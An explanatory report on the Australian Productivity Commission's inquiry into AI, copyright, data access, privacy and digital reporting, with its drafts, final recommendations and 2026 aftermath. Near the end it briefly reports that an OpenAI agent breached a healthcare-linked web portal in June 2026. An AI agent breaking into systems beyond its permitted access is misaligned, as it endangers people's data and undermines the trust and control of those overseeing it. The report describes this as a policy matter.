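| APRA AMCOS (songwriters and music publishers) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Australian Writers' Guild | Yes | No | Yes | No |
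| Screen Producers Australia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MEAA | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The claim that the PC had not met creative groups is overstated, because it had met two copyright organisations. It had also received written responses from many others, and the interim report cited five of these responses as evidence that developers were training AI models on copyrighted work without consent or payment. But the complaint is accurate for most of the sector, which got meetings only after the PC had published its question about an exception.

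One likely reason for the imbalance is that copyright was not among the reform areas the PC announced in May. The PC would have arranged its early meetings around those areas, and a technology company could have had views on several of them. The complaint still has some merit, because once the PC decided to ask about an exception, it could have met the people whose income was at stake before publishing.

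The lists do not give the date, length or subject of any meeting, or identify who requested it. They therefore do not show whether Google discussed copyright or data access, or whether a creative group missing from the first list was refused a meeting or never requested one. They also do not show which participants the PC met more than once, although there must have been some, since it held 193 meetings with 138 participants.

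The complaint about modelling is correct as far as the published work goes. The interim report's modelling appendix covers the use of data, the cost of privacy rules and AI's effect on productivity, but not creators' incomes or the benefits of a copyright exception. The PC could defend raising a possible change without these estimates while it was still asking for evidence, but creators were left with a large figure for AI's benefits and no figure for their possible losses.

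It is harder to judge whether the PC had made up its mind. The interim report left open the question of a copyright exception, although the PC had supported a broader one in the past. The PC also excluded copyright enforcement from the inquiry because the Attorney-General's Department was already working on it. That was a reasonable administrative ground, but the exclusion tilted the discussion towards developers, because the inquiry could still consider the exception they might want but not the stronger ways to act against unauthorised copying that some creators wanted.

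### The Senate hearing

The dispute reached Parliament through an inquiry into arts policy. Parliament of Australia's *National Cultural Policy* records that the Senate revived an inquiry into the government's 2023 cultural policy on 31 July 2025, five days before the interim report came out. The terms of reference covered "any other related matters", so the inquiry could consider AI. The Environment and Communications References Committee held a public hearing in Canberra on 30 September, the same day as the PC's copyright roundtable.

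Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* lists documents that participants gave the committee around the hearing. The author Anna Funder supplied an article she had written with Julia Powles for *The Guardian*, which described technology companies' use of books, music and films as "brazen theft". The Australasian Music Publishers' Association sent a letter before it appeared. The Human Technology Institute provided its submission to the Productivity Commission and a paper on AI regulation and productivity that it wrote with the e61 Institute, an economic research group. Lucy Hayward, chief executive of the Australian Society of Authors, later clarified her evidence.

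Senators received material on the copyright dispute and the wider argument over AI regulation while the Productivity Commission was still working on its final report.

### The government rules out the exception

In late October 2025, about six weeks before the PC's commissioners signed their final report, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception. The law firm Simpsons also dates the government's decision to October. The PC's terms of reference required it to take account of the government's "reform directions", which now clearly excluded such an exception.

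The PC could still have recommended an exception, but it proposed monitoring instead. This weakens the charge that it had settled on the exception in August. It does not disprove the charge, because the submissions may have changed the commissioners' minds, or the commissioners may have seen little point in recommending something the government had just rejected.

The Senate committee was due to report by 25 June 2026. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) responded to the committee's May 2024 interim report, whose three recommendations concerned festival funding, insurance and streaming services. The response did not mention AI or copyright.

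The government did address copyright in its response to a separate Senate inquiry on adopting AI. According to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), the government committed to "maintaining a strong copyright framework" and said it would consider AI's effects on the creative sector when consulting on its next cultural policy. It was still considering feedback from the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a standing forum the Attorney-General set up in 2023.

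The question of payment remained open. In November 2026 Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations in its final report. They ranged from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

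## The final report and its place in the government's productivity agenda

Two weeks after the interim report came out, Chalmers held an economic reform roundtable in Canberra from 19 to 21 August 2025. The PC had published all five interim reports in the weeks before, so the ministers, unions and business leaders attending could draw on the draft recommendations. At the end, Chalmers named ten areas for reform, including making AI a national priority, but this did not settle how the government would regulate AI.

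The government went much further in its National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025. According to the Productivity Commission, the plan aims to capture AI's economic benefits, spread them fairly and keep Australians safe. To limit harm, the government started from Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and moved away from the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in 2024. It also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new systems, share information on risks and work with regulators.

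This was close to what the PC had proposed in August, but the timing alone does not show that the PC caused it. The minister responsible for the guardrails had lost the portfolio in May, and companies such as Westpac had warned against burdensome rules in 2024.

King and Abramson submitted the final report on 10 December, three days before the 12-month deadline. The government released it on 19 December with the other four reports and an overview paper. The overview, the Productivity Commission's *Meeting the productivity challenge* (2025), includes a timeline for carrying out the reforms. The five reports contain 47 recommendations, six of them from this inquiry. The others cover areas such as company tax, teaching materials, preventive health care and emissions from electricity. Wood said that no single reform could return productivity growth to its long-term average, so governments would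 need many that reinforced each other.

### From seven draft recommendations to six

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in existing law | Finish, publish and act on gap analyses | Kept |
| AI-specific rules | Only where existing or technology-neutral rules cannot do the job | Kept, now naming the EU AI Act and the guardrails |
| Mandatory guardrails | Pause until the gap analyses are complete | No separate recommendation |
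| Copyright | Questions only | Monitor for three years, then possibly hold a review |
| Data access | New, lighter pathways outside the Consumer Data Right (CDR) | Simplify the CDR and make it more flexible |
| Privacy compliance | Optional pathway based on outcomes | General duty that replaces the existing principles |
| Right to erasure | Advice against it | No recommendation |
| Company financial reports | Compulsory digital reporting | Kept, with detail on format, timing and quality |

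### AI regulation after the National AI Plan

By December, the Productivity Commission knew of three completed gap analyses. One was Treasury's analysis of consumer law, which Treasury had not yet finished or published in August. It found that Parliament might need to amend the definition of "manufacturer" to clarify what businesses in the AI supply chain owe consumers.

The PC also set out four kinds of gap that agencies might find, with a remedy for each:

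- AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common, as with sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament should pass a technology-neutral law if it can.
- A law covers a harm but may not apply when someone uses AI to cause it. Parliament should amend the law to make clear that it does.
- A law applies to AI, but AI makes the harm much more likely, as with fraud. The government should first consider better enforcement or heavier penalties.
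- AI makes it hard to establish who is liable: the developer, the business using the system or the end user. The best remedy depends on the circumstances.

The last kind was the most disputed. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply to them, and that Australia needed an overarching AI law to make the others work. The Productivity Commission replied that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some high-risk uses and insufficient in others. This is a fair objection to a single set of rules, but it leaves open how a regulator would enforce existing laws against a system it cannot inspect.

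As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute suggested doing a fast, high-level gap analysis while work on the guardrails continued. The PC answered that the government had designed the 2024 guardrails without any gap analysis, so the guardrails could not show how the new rules would fit with the old. But the government could have revised the design as results came in, which is presumably why the Institute suggested doing both at once.

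The call to pause the guardrails probably disappeared because, after the National AI Plan, there was no longer much to pause. The Productivity Commission (PC) did not say this explicitly, but it welcomed the government's move and referred to the guardrails as a "previous proposal". Submissions probably do not explain the change, since the PC kept its view despite the 14 participants it listed as disagreeing with a delay to mandatory rules. It listed ten others that favoured a delay and three that supported gap analyses but had reservations about a pause. Almost all the ten were companies or business groups, while the 14 included unions, child-safety organisations and AI safety groups.

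Instead of proposing a pause on the guardrails, the final report includes them in its recommendation on last resorts, together with the EU AI Act. A pause would have ended once the gap analyses were complete, but the last-resort rule would also require the government to show that neither adapting an existing law nor passing a new technology-neutral one would be enough. The PC wanted the government to commit to this rule explicitly, which would go a little further than the plan's strong preference for existing law.

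The PC had long argued that Australia should follow overseas AI rules instead of writing its own, but its review of the 38 OECD countries found no common approach to follow. Places with broad AI laws, mainly in the European Union, produced about 35 per cent of the group's GDP, and places with narrow ones produced about 16 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent came from places that had passed no AI-specific law.

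### Why the PC chose to wait on copyright

Copyright had been a case study in the AI chapter but has its own chapter in the final report. The Productivity Commission called the hundreds of submissions on an exception for text and data mining "very important" in forming its view.

The Commission accepted rights holders' argument that licensing was working for books, music, films and news, but saw difficulties in applying it to the open web. By one estimate there are more than 200 million active websites, and their owners are often hard to identify. Each site is also worth so little to an AI developer that the cost of negotiating could exceed the value of the licence. Yet Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of the training data for many language models.

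The PC could not yet predict whether a licensing market for the open web would emerge, whether AI would raise or lower creators' incomes, or how far overseas courts would let developers copy without permission. More than 40 cases against AI developers were under way in the United States in May 2025. If American courts required licences, Australia's strict law would put the country at less of a disadvantage.

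The PC argued that a copyright exception introduced now might stop licensing markets from developing and would be difficult to undo. Parliament could repeal it, but that would not reverse any training of models done in the meantime. The PC therefore recommended three years of monitoring, after which the government "could" set up an independent review. The review might consider whether copyright is still the right way to reward people for creating new work, a much broader question than the one in the interim report.

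The PC called waiting "the productivity maximising option", but it had no estimate to support this. It found no modelling of how a change in copyright law would affect investment in AI training in Australia. The closest evidence came from Britain, where a commercial copyright exception might raise related investment by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the PC considered very modest.

The Attorney-General's October decision to rule out the exception may have made it easier for the Productivity Commission to wait. The Commission noted the decision but did not give it as a reason, and its own argument does not depend on it. It also said that most of the problems with an exception might diminish over time, and it left changes to copyright law within the scope of the later review. If it had simply been following the government, it would probably have dropped the idea.

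Neither side got everything it wanted. CSIRO, the national science agency, and a copyright group representing schools had asked for an exception limited to non-commercial work. The PC did not recommend one, and noted participants' concern that research often has commercial uses later. Several rights holders wanted developers to disclose their training data so that creators could check whether their work had been copied. The PC set out the arguments for and against disclosure but made no recommendation.

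### A simpler Consumer Data Right

Consultation influenced the change on data access more than any other change. After August, the Productivity Commission looked closely at two of its examples, retail loyalty schemes and farm machinery, and found that businesses were already solving much of the problem. Machinery makers had agreed on common standards, for instance, and shopping apps could read photographs of receipts. The commission no longer saw a clear gap for new rules to fill.

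The competition regulator, Mastercard and the Tech Council of Australia all argued for improving the CDR instead of building something alongside it. Use of the scheme was also growing, with about 821,000 consumers in the first half of 2025, 55 per cent more than in the previous six months, although some may have been counted twice.

The PC recommended that within two years the government let consumers share their CDR data with any third party they choose and make it easier for businesses to join the scheme. Later changes would align its privacy rules with the Privacy Act, add some government data such as tax records, and relax the accreditation and technical standards that make the CDR too costly for most sectors.

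Much of this followed the government's direction. The government had announced a "reset" of the CDR in August 2024 to cut costs, and Treasury was already consulting on sharing with third parties. But the Productivity Commission (PC) disagreed with two ideas under consideration. It thought a full ban on screen scraping, in which an app logs in as the customer and copies the data, was premature without a good substitute. It also warned against letting banks with assets under $5 billion leave the CDR. Although 98 per cent of data-sharing contracts were with the 22 banks that would remain, the PC thought exemptions could weaken a scheme whose value depends on covering the whole sector.

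The estimated benefit of up to $10 billion a year stayed the same when the recommendation changed, so the figure is little help in judging whether new pathways or a reformed CDR would be worth more.

### From an optional privacy pathway to a general duty

The Productivity Commission now recommended a single duty instead of the optional pathway. Every organisation the Privacy Act covers would have to deal with personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The factors to consider would include whether the benefit justifies the effect on people's privacy, whether the organisation needs to use the information in that way, and whether it has explained that use clearly. The duty would apply even if a person had consented. It would replace the Act's 13 privacy principles after a transition of about three years.

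The Attorney-General's Department and CSIRO had argued against offering several ways to comply, because this would add complexity and make the law harder to enforce. The PC agreed. The department is responsible for privacy law, so its submission also represented the view of part of the government.

Several academics and the Law Council supported a "fair and reasonable" test, but the PC acknowledged in a footnote that they had supported adding it to the existing principles. The government's 2023 review of the Privacy Act had also proposed adding it. Replacing the principles with the test was the PC's own idea. It argued that adding a test would only create another layer of obligations.

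The case for change rests partly on evidence that the current approach satisfies few people. In a survey of 1,000 Australians by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, only 7 per cent agreed that companies give consumers real choices to protect their privacy online. The Productivity Commission also estimated that about 10,000 larger firms spend a total of $2 billion a year on the direct costs of privacy. The new duty would save only part of that, and in the first few years it might add to the cost while businesses waited for guidance and court decisions on what "fair and reasonable" means.

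The PC dropped its advice against a right to erasure from its recommendations, but it did not endorse such a right. It did not explain the change in the privacy chapter.

### Detail on digital financial reporting

The proposal for digital reporting changed least. In a digital report, each figure carries a standard tag, so software can recognise it as, for example, a company's current assets for 2023–24 and compare it with the same item in other reports. The Productivity Commission still wanted to make digital reporting compulsory, and now specified that companies would use an existing Australian set of tags and iXBRL, a format that both people and computers can read. The corporate regulator, ASIC, would oversee data quality, and anyone could download the reports for free.

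Much of this detail came from submissions. Several submitters asked for a staged start, and the PC agreed, leaving Treasury to set the timetable. XBRL International wanted the mandate to cover sustainability reports from the beginning. Others preferred to add them later, some citing a 2023 Treasury paper which said that digital climate reports should not come before digital financial ones. The PC left sustainability reports for later.

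The final report suggested that digital reports might eventually cost companies 40 per cent less than paper or PDF ones. It based this on a Deloitte estimate of $25,000 a year for digital reports and a Treasury estimate of about $42,100, adjusted for inflation, for paper or PDF ones. The comparison is weak because Treasury's figure includes auditing and Deloitte's may not. Deloitte also estimated that a company's first digital report would cost $76,000.

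### What followed in 2026

Early coverage of the final report emphasised different changes for different readers. The law firm Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* put the privacy duty first, ahead of AI. On the day of the release, Copyright Agency's *Productivity Commission reports released* (2025) highlighted the copyright recommendation for the agency's members.

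The government released the report within nine days of receiving it, well before the tabling deadline. A brief web and news search on 6 December 2026 found no formal government response to the inquiry. The search did not cover the 2026 Budget or departments' work on each recommendation, so the government may have acted on some of them.

A year without a formal response would not be unusual. The Senate committee on adopting AI finished its work in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply more than 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. The reply follows the same three aims as the National AI Plan, which suggests the government's general approach to AI had not changed since December.

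The final report at least records where matters stood on some of the other recommendations at the end of 2025. The government planned to bring non-bank lenders into the CDR from July 2026. Treasury had reviewed the secrecy rules that stop people sharing their tax records through the scheme, but had not announced the result. On copyright, the Attorney-General's Department was consulting its reference group about paid collective licences, an option the Productivity Commission thought would be difficult to run for millions of websites.

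Productivity remained on the government's agenda. In September 2026, *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan 2026) reported on a Treasury paper that found limited effects of AI on the labour market so far but expected them to accelerate, unevenly across sectors. In new work, the PC is examining whether companies' non-financial reporting could meet its aims more efficiently, with a final report due by February 2027 (Productivity Commission, *Business reporting requirements*). In November it published *Reducing barriers to business dynamism* (2026), an interim report on barriers to starting, expanding and closing businesses.

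The strongest challenge to the PC's approach to AI came from Parliament. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the incident was not disclosed until September. The Joint Select Committee on AI, which Parliament had set up in August, wrote to the Prime Minister with early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI apologised and said it would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

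The breach resembles the PC's fourth kind of gap. Breaking into a computer system was already illegal, but it is less clear who is liable when an AI agent does it. The PC would have had the government check the existing law before writing rules specific to AI. The committee proposed AI-specific measures straight away, and in November it added a new safety regulator.

The committee also wanted to act sooner than the PC on copyright. It asked the government to review copyright settings, while the PC's timetable meant a review would not begin before the end of 2028. The committee's co-chair, opposition senator Jonno Duniam, said, "Australian copyright holders need to have control over how their material is used."

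The committee still shared the PC's interest in attracting AI investment. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee's final report supports building data centres and training advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them.
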